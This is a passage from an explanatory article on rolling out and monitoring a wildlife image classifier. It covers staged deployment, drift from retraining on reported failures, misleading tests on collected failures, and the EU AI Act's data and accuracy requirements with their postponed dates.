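The safest first stage is to run the new classifier on live images in the background while people still use the old one's answers. This shows whether the two disagree more often than expected, and on which cameras. The developer can then use the new classifier's answers for 1% of cameras or users, chosen at random, then 10%, and then all of them. Each stage should last long enough to include nights, weekends and bad weather.

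After that, the developer can check a regular random sample to see whether conditions have changed. With 400 images a month and an error rate of about 5%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so detecting smaller changes takes several months of samples. The developer should also track π, the share of images that are corrupted. A new phone model or a damaged lens can make corrupted images much more common, and the classifier that was the better choice when π was 2% may no longer be the better choice at 10%.

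### Repeated retraining on failures

If developers try to improve each new version by adding the misclassified images that users report to the training set, then over several rounds the training set becomes steadily less like the images the classifier sees in deployment.

Suppose the wildlife project starts with 10,000 training pictures, 2% of them noisy, and each round adds 1,000 pictures that the current classifier got wrong. Noisy pictures account for 17% of its errors, so if that share stays the same, each round adds 170 noisy pictures. After ten rounds, 1,900 of the 20,000 training pictures are noisy, or 9.5%, almost five times their share in deployment. Half of the training set is now pictures that some earlier version got wrong, so deer that look like foxes are far more common in it than in the forest.

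Testing on the collected failures can also make each new version look better than it is. The old classifier scores 0% on its own failures by definition, so almost any other classifier will do better. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 errors on 1,000 pictures and share 50 of them. The new one corrects half of the old one's failures but makes 50 new errors, so it is no more accurate overall. Even a different random start changes many answers. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with cats and dogs, on average only 78% of the networks that differed just in their random start agreed on the label of a test image.

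Testing on a fixed random sample from deployment reveals the problem, as long as nobody trains on that sample. In the example, both classifiers would score 90% on it. If accuracy on the collected failures rises from round to round while accuracy on the fixed sample stays level or falls, retraining is fitting the classifier to the failures at the expense of ordinary pictures. The drift can show up even before retraining, if the shares of noisy pictures and of each animal in the training set are compared with those in the fixed sample.

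The fixed sample goes out of date as conditions change, and a developer who uses it to choose among dozens of versions of the classifier will eventually pick one that suits those particular pictures. Drawing a new random sample every few months reduces both problems. Adding randomly chosen pictures along with the failures in each round of retraining limits the drift itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

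The EU's AI Act will require some developers to check how well their data match deployment. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in some regulated products and certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative for its purpose, and reflect the setting in which people will use it. Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is a concern when a classifier adapts to its own predictions.

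The Act sets no numerical threshold for representativeness and doesn't require λ to equal π. A training set with many artificially corrupted images could plausibly comply if the developer can justify it and test the result on representative data, but that is an interpretation of the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
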